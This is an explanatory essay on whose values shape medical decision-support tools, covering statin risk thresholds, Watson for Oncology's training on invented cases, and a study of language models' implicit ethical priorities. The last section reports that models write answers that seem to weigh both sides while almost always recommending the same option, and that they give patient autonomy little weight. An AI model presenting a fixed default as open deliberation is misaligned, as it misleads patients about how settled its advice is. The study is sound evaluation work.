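# Whose values guide AI decision support in medicine and transport, and how disclosure of training data can make them answerable

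## How value judgements enter a decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that gives a decision-maker a prediction, ranking or recommendation, or makes the decision itself within set limits. Hospitals use such systems to rank patients for donor organs, read scans and suggest treatments. In an automated vehicle, similar software determines when to brake and what to steer around. Many of these systems use machine learning. A developer runs a program over thousands or millions of past cases, called the training data, to produce a model that applies the patterns in those cases to new ones.

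A decision-support system depends on value judgements as well as facts. Somebody must decide, for example, whether a missed cancer is worse than a needless operation, and how much worse. Such judgements are older than AI. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes today's language models as the latest in a long line of probabilistic models in medicine, all of which required value judgements from the people who built and installed them. These judgements are easiest to see in a simple score with few parts.

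### One patient and one risk score

A 57-year-old woman who has never had heart disease might wonder whether to take a statin, a daily tablet that lowers cholesterol and with it the chance of a heart attack or stroke. Her blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function are average for the United States, and she does not smoke or have diabetes. Her doctor would probably consult PREVENT, a set of risk equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 and US cardiologists adopted in their March 2026 guideline. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a woman like her has about a 3% chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

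That figure depends first on whose records the developers used. They fitted PREVENT to data from more than 3 million contemporary US adults. The older Pooled Cohort Equations came from studies of mostly Black and White participants and overestimate risk today. But many people in recent records went on to take statins, which lowers the rate of heart attacks that the equations reproduce. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) followed 193,885 patients of one Californian health system for ten years, nearly half of whom filled at least one statin prescription. In one group, the average PREVENT estimate of 8.6% was close to the 8.1% of patients who had a heart attack or stroke, but the rate was 13.5% among those who never took a statin and 6.1% among those who did. The true gap is probably smaller, because a patient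 who had a heart attack before any prescription counted as untreated. The choice of records is therefore partly a choice between serving a patient deciding whether to start a statin, who wants to know her risk without one, and a planner forecasting hospital admissions, who wants the risk under ordinary care.

How developers group people matters too. In May 2023, NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the health service in England, recommended a different score, QRISK3. Its committee noticed that people with depression were in the same category as people with schizophrenia in the data behind QRISK3, so the score may understate the risk for people with schizophrenia. The committee still recommended the score and asked doctors to use their judgement.

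A model's target is the outcome it is trained to predict. The woman's 3% covers heart attack, stroke and heart failure together. When deciding on statins, US doctors use a narrower version that leaves out heart failure, so her risk on it is lower. It also leaves out operations to reopen arteries in patients with no earlier heart attack or stroke, because doctors differ widely in when they operate, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). If the developers had chosen the cost of care as the target, the score would rank patients by spending rather than by illness.

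This woman's risk also depends on the time horizon. It is low over ten years, but over thirty, Krishnan and colleagues' figure for an average woman climbs from 2.5% at age 30 to 20.5% at 59. The choice of horizon affects many people. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), 16 million US adults under 60 have a ten-year risk below 3% and a thirty-year risk of 10% or more. The US guideline now lets doctors consider statins for them. NICE considered lifetime scores but declined to base treatment on them because it could not reliably assess their accuracy, though it does suggest them as an aid to conversation. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about how many years of taking tablets a healthier old age is worth.

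The threshold is the predicted risk above which a system recommends action. In the United States, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) says treatment "can be considered" from 3% and "should be considered" from 5%. NICE advises doctors to offer a statin at 10%, using a different risk score. US doctors call a risk of 2.9% "low" and a risk of 3.0% "borderline", although the two are almost identical. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) object to such labels because they discard information that patients could use to set their own thresholds.

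Treatment thresholds can affect who is eligible more than the risk equation does. Earlier researchers had projected that using PREVENT with the old 7.5% cut-off would make 14.3 million fewer Americans eligible for statins. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, found that the full package, with its lower thresholds, longer horizon and other new criteria, made 11.2 million more eligible. Guideline Central gives two main reasons for the 3% threshold. The first is that statins did more good than harm in trials at event rates of 3% and above. The second is that 3% on the new equations selects about as many adults as 5% did on the old ones, which concerns continuity and has little to do with any one patient's benefit or harm.

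### Deriving the threshold

There is a more principled way to draw the line. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. If the doctor acts and the disease is there, the patient gains B, the benefit of acting on a true case. If the doctor acts and the disease is absent, the patient suffers H, the harm of acting on a false one. On average, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Collecting p on one side gives p × (H + B) > H, and so

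p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the rule to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived related thresholds for when to order a test and when to treat without one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the units do not matter. That ratio is a weight, a number that fixes how much one consideration counts against another.

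If H is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of prostate biopsy, where a doctor who acts at 10% is treating a missed aggressive cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. If B is 1 instead, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Two men with the same predicted risk of 20% should then get opposite advice from doctors using these two thresholds, and neither doctor has made a mistake.

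Few men would set B at 1 for a cancer that can kill them. Vickers and colleagues would think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy, a view that is itself a mild value judgement. But even within their range, different values can lead to different decisions. A father of young children might accept a biopsy at a 5% risk, while an older man who dreads invasive procedures might wait for 20%. At a predicted risk of 10%, only the father should have the biopsy.

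Wynants and colleagues apply the rule to ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, against 15 in 100 when doctors find the cancer, so B is 80. Needless surgery seriously harms about 5 in 100, so H is 5. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, the model catches 98% of cancers and wrongly flags 39% of the women whose tumours are benign. A statistician might prefer the threshold with the fewest total errors, which was 31% in their dataset. That reduces false alarms to 15%, but the model then misses 12% of cancers instead of 2%. Choosing the threshold this way treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation, a value judgement that no dataset of tumours could show to be right or wrong.

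The rule fits diagnosis, where the patient either has the disease now or does not. Statins need a slightly different rule, because a preventive drug can cause side effects in anyone who takes it, including the people it saves. Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the risk of harm from treatment by the proportion of events that treatment prevents, then multiply the result by how bad the patient considers the harm compared with the event. In an example with numbers from Vickers and colleagues, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users, so treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, the threshold drops to 5%. Either threshold doubles for a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack.

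### Values that conflict

B and H each combine several considerations. Medical ethicists usually sort these under four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Autonomy means respect for a patient's informed choices. Beneficence is the duty to do good, nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harm, and justice is the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. The framework does not rank the four, so people can use it to identify a conflict between principles but have to decide for themselves how to resolve it.

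*Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reviews 115 studies and counts 44 value conflicts. One concerns a device that helps people with dementia find their way around a city. Leaving the route to the user respects their autonomy but risks their walking into traffic, while directing every step prevents harm but takes away much of the freedom that made the outing worthwhile. In the ovarian example, beneficence conflicts with nonmaleficence because a lower threshold finds more cancers but injures more healthy women. Justice also matters when specialists are scarce. Wynants and colleagues point out that when waiting lists are long, each false alarm delays somebody who does need care, so a cautious referral that is good for one patient may be unfair to the next.

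Equity, another value that comes up throughout medical AI, is fair treatment of groups, including those that past care or past data served badly. It can conflict with accuracy, and so with beneficence, as it did in the equation that doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. Yu and colleagues write that the adjustment brought estimates closer to measured kidney function, but critics feared that it delayed Black patients' eligibility for a transplant.

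Privacy is a person's control over who sees and uses information about them. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon note that a care robot that records everything can monitor a patient's health more effectively, but the patient is then never alone. Privacy can also conflict with equity, because checking whether a model works for a minority group requires recording who belongs to it.

### Who decides

Someone has to assign numbers to B and H, and at least seven parties could do it. The patient lives with the result. The clinician has seen the outcomes, but Wynants and colleagues warn that physicians' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, which "ultimately matter more". The developer often decides by default. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) describes developers who at times work in relative isolation from the clinicians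 and patients their choices affect. A hospital chooses which system to install and often when it raises an alert. A payer can make the chosen values irrelevant by restricting coverage. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany* reports that German statutory insurance covered statins for people without artery disease only above a ten-year risk of 20%, well above the thresholds in international guidelines. Members of the public can deliberate in a citizens' jury, which hears evidence before it reaches a view. A legislature can set the rule for everyone by statute.

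These parties want different things, which is why Yu and colleagues could change the language model GPT-4's advice on growth hormone for one short boy by having it answer as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. Averaging their preferences does not solve this, since a threshold that reflects a whole population's values may suit few of its members. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends choosing thresholds beforehand, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups, and expecting a range of them. That seems right for a biopsy, but it does not help with a donor organ, where satisfying one patient's preference puts another patient at a disadvantage.

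### Disclosure, audit and contestability

Disclosure means publishing how a decision was made, for people who had no part in it but may want to know. Developers commonly do this in a model card, a short standard document that states a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. A good model card includes subgroup performance, the model's accuracy measured separately for groups such as women, children or patients with dark skin. Dataset documentation describes how the data was collected, who is in it and who is missing.

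An audit tests a system's behaviour or results against a stated standard, and can be done by the system's maker or by outsiders. Lee and colleagues in effect audited PREVENT from outside, which they could do because the equations are public and their health system's pharmacy records showed who had taken statins. A description of the training data might have raised the suspicion that treatment was masking risk, but measuring the gap required ten years of records from other people.

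Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and have it changed. Disclosure does not guarantee it, as the kidney equation shows. Any doctor could read the equation's race term in print from 1999, but major hospitals started to challenge it only in 2020, Yu and colleagues report. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race. The challengers were institutions with expertise and influence, and there was a body able to change the rule. A patient who found the same formula in a journal in 2010 lacked that expertise and influence and had no such body to turn to.

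*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) notes that, under US rules on access to medical records, patients may now see AI risk scores directly. But seeing "2.8%, low" in her file gives the 57-year-old no say in where the cutoff for "low" is set.

People can also contest a system's value judgements when very little about it has been disclosed. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon relay the argument that people often want transparency for the sake of accountability, and that suitable procedures can provide accountability by other means. NICE has such a procedure for statins. Doctors in England should not rule out a statin merely because a patient's QRISK3 score is under 10% if she has an informed preference for taking one. She can challenge the threshold in the consulting room without knowing anything about the data behind the score.

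## Watson for Oncology: treatment advice built on one hospital's preferences

Watson for Oncology, which IBM began selling in the mid-2010s, ranked possible treatments for cancer patients, whereas a statin score gives a doctor and patient a number and leaves the choice of treatment to them. The software took a patient's details from the medical record, including age, stage of disease, test results and other illnesses, and prompted the doctor to check them. It then marked each treatment green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" or red for "not recommended", with links to studies and information about side effects. Fortune (2018) reported that, according to IBM, 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products.

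The recommendations came from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer hospital in New York that agreed in 2012 to train the system. IBM relied on expert opinion partly because there is often no better standard. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, point out that a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, but no comparable test can show which treatment is best for one patient. Trials cover only some kinds of patient, and experts disagree about how to treat the rest.

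### Real patients and invented ones

IBM executives described the training data as the records of real patients. John Kelly, a senior vice president, said in 2018 that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". But according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), two internal presentations from 2017 described the training cases as "synthetic", meaning that MSK doctors and IBM engineers had made them up. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, wrote the presentations. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and IBM had set the numbers without advice from statisticians. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had taught the system which treatment to recommend.

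MSK defended the method. Its doctors had started with historical cases in 2014, but IBM decided that invented cases, designed to represent groups of MSK patients, would work better. Cancer care changes quickly, so old records contain outdated treatments. Invented cases could also include options that few MSK patients had received. These are reasonable arguments, but an invented patient has no outcome, so the system could learn only which treatments the doctors preferred, not whether they had worked. Nigam Shah, a data scientist at Stanford, told STAT that customers thought they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital but were getting that of a small subset.

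Norden's slides noted that MSK's advice sometimes departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which oncologists widely consult. The slides also gave an example of a plain error. The system recommended a combination that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. MSK believed the recommendation came from testing and that no real patient received it. The slides did not mention any harm to patients.

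In September 2017, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said of training data that "you must be transparent about it". Yet a product page from that February referred to "thousands of historical cases", and Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) notes that, after the leak, IBM still claimed to have used real patients' data. One page of accurate dataset documentation, with the number of cases, their origin and the number of doctors, would have shown a hospital in Bangkok or Beijing whose preferences the system reflected. Without it, hospitals had to find out by comparing the system's advice with that of their own doctors.

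### Agreement with doctors abroad

In these comparisons, called concordance studies, researchers enter a hospital's cases into the system and count how often its options include the treatment that the hospital's own doctors chose. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Jie, Zhiying and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies, with 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. The rate of agreement was 82% when either a green or an amber option counted, based on the eight studies that allowed this calculation, and 53% when only green counted.

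On the looser measure, agreement ranged from 89% for breast cancer to 58% for stomach cancer, where surgical methods and guidelines differ between China and the United States. Some disagreements reflected drug availability. Chinese oncologists often treat lung cancer with icotinib and Endostar, which Watson did not offer, and in one study adding them would have raised agreement from 66% to 93%. Disagreements also arose over price, as when Watson recommended trastuzumab for one form of breast cancer but the drug's price often forced Chinese patients to start with chemotherapy instead.

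Agreement was also lower for sicker patients. In colorectal cancer it was 91% at stages I to III and 75% at stage IV, when the cancer has spread. When only Watson's green ("recommended") options counted as agreement, the rate was also lower for colorectal patients over 70 and for those already weakened by illness. Side effects matter most relative to extra months of life for these patients, so some of the disagreement may have been about values, but the studies did not record enough to tell.

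High agreement would not have shown that the advice was good, because concordance can at most show that a system is no worse than the local doctors, as Di Nucci and colleagues explain. That may be enough for a hospital that wants to save time, but a system better than the doctors would sometimes have to disagree with them. Norden's own criticism was that IBM's concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

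*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), an IBM-funded study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, used a stronger design. It paired 313 Watson recommendations with the treatments patients had actually received. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged them without knowing which was which. In 70% of pairs the treatments were identical or both acceptable. The panel rejected only Watson's option in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19 and both in 28, so it found Watson's advice unacceptable 24% of the time and the doctors' decisions 15% of the time. The result probably favors Watson, because the researchers left out cases where its recommended treatment was unavailable in Thailand. But "acceptable" meant consistent with Bumrungrad's own practice,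 so the panel was judging advice based on another hospital's preferences by Bumrungrad's.

Two of the panel's decisions show how values affect treatment decisions. The panel rejected the chemotherapy Watson recommended for a 75-year-old with lung cancer as too toxic at that age. Another patient, a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer, had received palliative radiation, which is meant to provide comfort. The panel sided with Watson in that case because the "patient should receive chemotherapy". The panel's published reason does not mention what the patient wanted.

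Hospitals could contest the advice by declining to buy the product. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen did so after a pilot, partly because Watson's recommendations agreed poorly with those of its doctors. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### McDougall's argument

The best-known ethical criticism of Watson, from the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, would apply even if every recommendation had been medically sound. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) starts from the ideal of shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes goals, and they choose together. On this view, two people with the same tumour may rightly choose differently. One may want every available round of chemotherapy, while the other may want to spend the time at home without nausea.

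Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the length of time a patient lives without the cancer returning. It applied this value to every patient, whether or not they shared it. The value was also hidden, because the system did not prompt anyone to ask what the ranking was for, so a doctor and patient could easily take the top option as the right answer. Medicine spent decades moving away from paternalism, in which the doctor decides what is best for the patient, and McDougall fears that a fixed and hidden value would bring it back with the computer in the doctor's place.

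McDougall argues that the patient's own goals should determine how treatments are ranked. If the doctor asks about her wishes only once the list is on the screen, she is reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's goals. McDougall therefore argues that systems should be "value-flexible", able to rank the options differently for patients who want different things. Designers would have to do more than in the older approach of value-sensitive design, where they usually look for values that a whole community shares.

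The premise that patients differ is hard to dispute. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up* (Parsons, Adams and Engelberts, 2025) gives the example of frail older people with a broken hip. Those who have pain relief and comfort care report a similar quality of life and similar satisfaction to those who have surgery, even though surgery seems the obvious treatment.

The claim that Watson maximised survival is less secure. If one or two doctors supplied the answers for each cancer, the colours presumably reflected their whole judgement, including their views on side effects. Disease-free survival also means little for patients whose cancer is too widespread to cure, and their wishes are likely to differ most. Watson's rankings were therefore probably based on something less clear than "live as long as possible". This strengthens the complaint about hidden values,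 because even IBM might have struggled to say which values the rankings reflected.

"Paternalism" may also be the wrong word. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, which raises the same concern about Watson, defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against that person's expressed preference. Watson did not override patients' preferences, because it did not collect any. *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine* (2026) describes the problem more exactly, saying that a system can undermine a patient's autonomy without anyone acting against her if its makers assume her values without saying so and build them into the software.

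### Advice or decision

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, thought the danger exaggerated. He complained that Watson used machine learning and was not AI. Most computer scientists regard machine learning as a branch of AI, and the label does not affect whether a ranking favours survival. Di Nucci also argued that software with large amounts of data can take account of each patient's values better than an overworked oncologist can. That may be true of some future system, and McDougall hopes for one too. But the Watson that hospitals could buy was trained on a few hundred invented cases per cancer.

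Di Nucci's better argument is that Watson gave advice and did not make decisions. He says respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence for it. Doctors have always had a favourite option in mind, and nobody concluded that they should stop giving advice. But a patient can ask her doctor why he prefers an option. In their later chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues warn about the doctor who answers "It's what Watson recommends", because the patient cannot question an absent authority. They also accept that IBM turned one contested goal into the default by choosing disease-free survival, which concedes a good part of McDougall's case.

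Di Nucci worries at the end that adding patients' values to the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is a real risk if the software blends everything into one score, since a doctor could not tell whether chemotherapy ranked low because it works badly or because the patient dreads it. The remedy is to display the medical estimates separately from the patient's priorities. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that the original argument was not alarmist and had described opportunities as well as risks.

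*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, a 2021 contribution to the exchange by the Ghent University philosophers Debrabander and Mertes, distinguished two ways such a system can affect autonomy. The way it presents results may affect how well a patient decides. A green label, for example, may discourage her from weighing the options. The way it produces results may also affect what she is able to do. If the doctors who trained it never included a treatment, she may never hear of it, even if the screen presents the results neutrally. Changing the colours would therefore not have helped a Chinese patient whose best option was icotinib.

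They also propose measuring the effect by value-congruence, the degree to which the treatment a patient ends up with matches what she says matters to her. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. It would help settle whether it matters that patients see a ranked list before anyone asks about their goals, a question McDougall and Di Nucci could only argue about. A hospital could ask some patients about their goals before showing the ranking and others afterwards, then compare how well the two groups' treatments match their goals.

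### Building in the patient's values

The simplest design adjusts a threshold to the patient. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues for AI that looks for disease in scans. Such a system may now recommend follow-up whenever the probability of cancer exceeds, say, 80%, without showing the doctor the probability or the threshold, which programmers often set. Creel and colleagues would give patients a short questionnaire before the examination. It might ask whether they agree that an overlooked cancer is a worse risk than complications from surgery on a harmless growth. The system would use a lower threshold for patients who agree, and perhaps one of 90% for those who dread unnecessary treatment.

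Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected the present arrangement and the option of letting the software set the personal threshold by itself, because both leave out the doctor. They preferred a version in which the doctor sees the probability and chooses the threshold in light of the patient's answers.

Turning a patient's answers into a number is the difficult step. By the threshold formula, a threshold of 80% implies that a needless follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and 90% implies that it is nine times as bad. Very few people can hold either view, even among those who hate hospitals. Agreeing with a statement shows which way a patient leans but not how far, so a questionnaire used to set the threshold would have to ask about trade-offs in numbers, such as how many needless biopsies she would accept to find one cancer.

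Treatment involves several outcomes at once, so a value-flexible Watson would need weights as well. Suppose treatment A scores 90 out of 100 for survival and 30 for comfort, while treatment B scores 60 and 80. If a patient gives survival a weight of w and comfort the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

A: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B: 60w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 20w.

A ranks first when 80w is greater than 50, which means survival carries more than 62.5% of the weight. For a patient who gives survival 80% of the weight, A beats B by 78 to 64. For one who weights the two criteria equally, B beats A by 70 to 60. The medical scores are the same for both patients, and the doctor can see where their priorities changed the order. Researchers call this approach multicriteria decision analysis. The meta-analysis *Clarifying Values* found that it led to decisions more in line with patients' values than other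 methods of clarifying those values, but found no difference in how torn patients felt.

One objection is that preferences are unstable. A healthy person filling in a form may dread surgery, then want it badly after a diagnosis. The weights reduce this problem somewhat, because a patient who wavers between giving survival a weight of 70% and 90% gets treatment A either way. If she wavers between 50% and 70%, the ranking of treatments changes, and her doctor has good reason to ask her again before proceeding.

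Workload is another concern. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, which considers language models in the consent process, warns that a digital tool gives patients one more thing to think about and that they may click through it as they do with terms and conditions. Staff also need time to discuss the answers. In one Chinese study that Jie and colleagues cite, Watson produced its report about eight minutes faster than a team of specialists reached its view, and a hospital could use that time for a short conversation.

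Liability is harder to resolve. Suppose a patient's questionnaire answers raise her threshold to 50%, her estimated risk from a scan is 40%, and she turns out to have cancer. A court might have to decide whether she made an informed choice or whether the doctor or developer set an unsafe threshold. Leaving the final choice with the doctor makes responsibility clearer but gives the doctor a reason to ignore the questionnaire. However, Parsons and colleagues report that the Netherlands has amended its law on medical treatment to require doctors to actively include patients' preferences in decisions.

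Recent research with the public supports the concern more than any particular remedy. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the UK about medical AI. Seventeen of them placed themselves in a minority or marginalised group. Participants were mostly hopeful, but their worries included losing autonomy and being treated by systems that do not reflect their values. The researchers used a prototype emergency-room triage system as their example and did not offer a tool that adapts to a patient's answers, so the interviews cannot show whether such a tool would have reassured participants.

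## Language models that give clinical advice

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions. Unlike Watson for Oncology, it can change its advice when a user asks it to take another point of view. Yu and colleagues got conflicting advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 this way in their 2024 growth-hormone example. The patient was a 14-year-old boy whose case was borderline. He had always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test, below the usual US cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 in many other countries. No known disease explained his height.

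GPT-4 strongly recommended starting growth hormone as soon as possible when it wrote to the insurer as the boy's specialist. When it replied as the insurer's representative, it refused to pay on the grounds that there was no clear medical need. Both letters relied on the same finding, that the boy's bones had matured to those of a 15-year-old. In the specialist's letter this was a sign that time for treatment was running out, and in the insurer's it was a sign that he was growing normally.

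The example is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers told GPT-4 to request treatment in the first letter. The insurer's prompt left the answer open, and GPT-4 still wrote a refusal, perhaps because insurers often refuse treatment in the letters it was trained on. But someone who read only one of the letters could not have guessed how easily the same software would produce the opposite argument. Most people who ask a model for medical advice do not assign it a role, so the advice reflects its default priorities, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

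### Inferring values from decisions

Asking a model which values it ranks highest is unreliable, because models, like physicians, often make choices that conflict with the values they state. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) therefore infer values from decisions. Their instrument, VALUEPRISM, contains 50 invented cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want doctors to continue life support, while several clinicians worry that the treatment has become disproportionate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited nearly half of those they kept.

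For each of the four principles, an option has a tag of +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. In a psychiatric emergency, for example, a doctor must choose between holding a patient in hospital involuntarily and discharging them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If discharge has the opposite tags, subtracting them from the hold's tags gives +2 each for beneficence and nonmaleficence, and −2 each for autonomy and justice.

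The researchers then use logistic regression, a standard method for relating a choice between two options to several factors at once. It finds the four weights that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases. If p is the probability of choosing the hold and each w is a weight, the equation for this case is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2w(beneficence) + 2w(nonmaleficence) − 2w(autonomy) − 2w(justice).

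A doctor who repeatedly sacrifices other principles to protect autonomy gets a large autonomy weight. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Working backwards from the published shares shows what they imply for the psychiatric patient. Only differences between weights matter in this case, so the justice weight can be set at 0. The physicians as a group then have weights of about 0.320 for autonomy, 0.209 for beneficence and 0.036 for nonmaleficence. The right-hand side comes to 2 × (0.209 + 0.036 − 0.320), or −0.15, which makes p about 46%, a slight lean towards discharge. GPT-5.2's weights, in the same order, are −0.221, 0.409 and −0.042, which make p about 76%, a clear lean towards the hold.

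### Consistent models and divided doctors

Twenty-five US physicians answered each of the 50 cases once, and in January 2026 the researchers gave every case to each of 12 models ten times. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. They still recommended an option about 99% of the time when the researchers stopped telling them to pick one.

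The written answers gave little sign of this, since most discussed values on both sides before recommending an option. A patient could reasonably read such an answer as an open-minded weighing of her case, although the model would almost certainly recommend the same option if she asked again.

The models differed from one another in what they favoured. These are the shares for the physicians as a group, for seven of the 12 models and for a newer OpenAI model that the researchers tested in July.

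| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
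| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's and each physician's profile lies from the pooled physicians' profile. Eight of the 12 models fell within the distance that covers 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with the physicians' 43.7%.

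Most models are within the physicians' range, but this offers limited reassurance because the range is very wide. One physician gave autonomy 17% and another gave it 81%. Some of that spread is probably due to chance, since each physician's profile comes from just 50 single answers. A second analysis that allows for this noise found that eight of the 12 models are probably outside the range, though it may make the physicians look more alike than they are. The gap is clearer on autonomy alone, where all 12 models gave a smaller share than the physicians did as a group, and six gave less than any individual physician did.

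The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and may not represent US doctors, let alone doctors elsewhere. No patients took part, so the study cannot show whether the doctors' or the models' choices are closer to what patients want. The forced choice also excludes much of what a good doctor would do in a hard case, such as calling a relative or suggesting a compromise.

The tags are a more serious weakness. Eight physicians re-tagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new tags, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, and the top value stayed the same for 6. The comparison with physicians changed less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that some models had different priorities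 from these physicians, but exact figures, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 52.6% for nonmaleficence, are not reliable.

OpenAI partly funded the research, and its GPT-5.2 drafted the cases on which it was later tested. This doesn't seem to have biased the results in OpenAI's favor, since GPT-5.2 differed most from the physicians. The profiles go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. It gave autonomy about twice the share that GPT-5.2 had, and fell just inside the physicians' range. Newer models have appeared since.

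### One model's values at scale

Suppose 1,000 patients face a decision on which doctors split 55 to 45. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 550 will get one recommendation and 450 the other. If they all ask the same model, they will probably all get the same recommendation. Some patients will get unsuitable advice in both cases, but a patient who doubts her doctor can ask another, who may well disagree.

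A second model is less useful than a second doctor for getting a different opinion. Two models in the study made the same choice in 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 38% to 82% for two physicians. Chandak and colleagues consider showing doctors the answers of several models with different priorities, but point out that someone would have to decide which models to include and how to count their votes, which is another value judgement.

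The other option is to make one model adapt to each patient, as McDougall wanted Watson to do. Researchers call this steerability, the degree to which a model applies different values on request. Writing a letter in character is not the same as adjusting a recommendation to fit a patient, so the growth-hormone letters make steerability look easier than it is. In one check, Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden details of each case, for instance by having a patient prefer the other treatment. Three models departed from their usual choice in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original question. The researchers take this as evidence that the models respond to values. But the models also kept their original recommendation about three-quarters of the time, which seems high for dilemmas designed to be close, even though a patient's wish does not settle every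 case.

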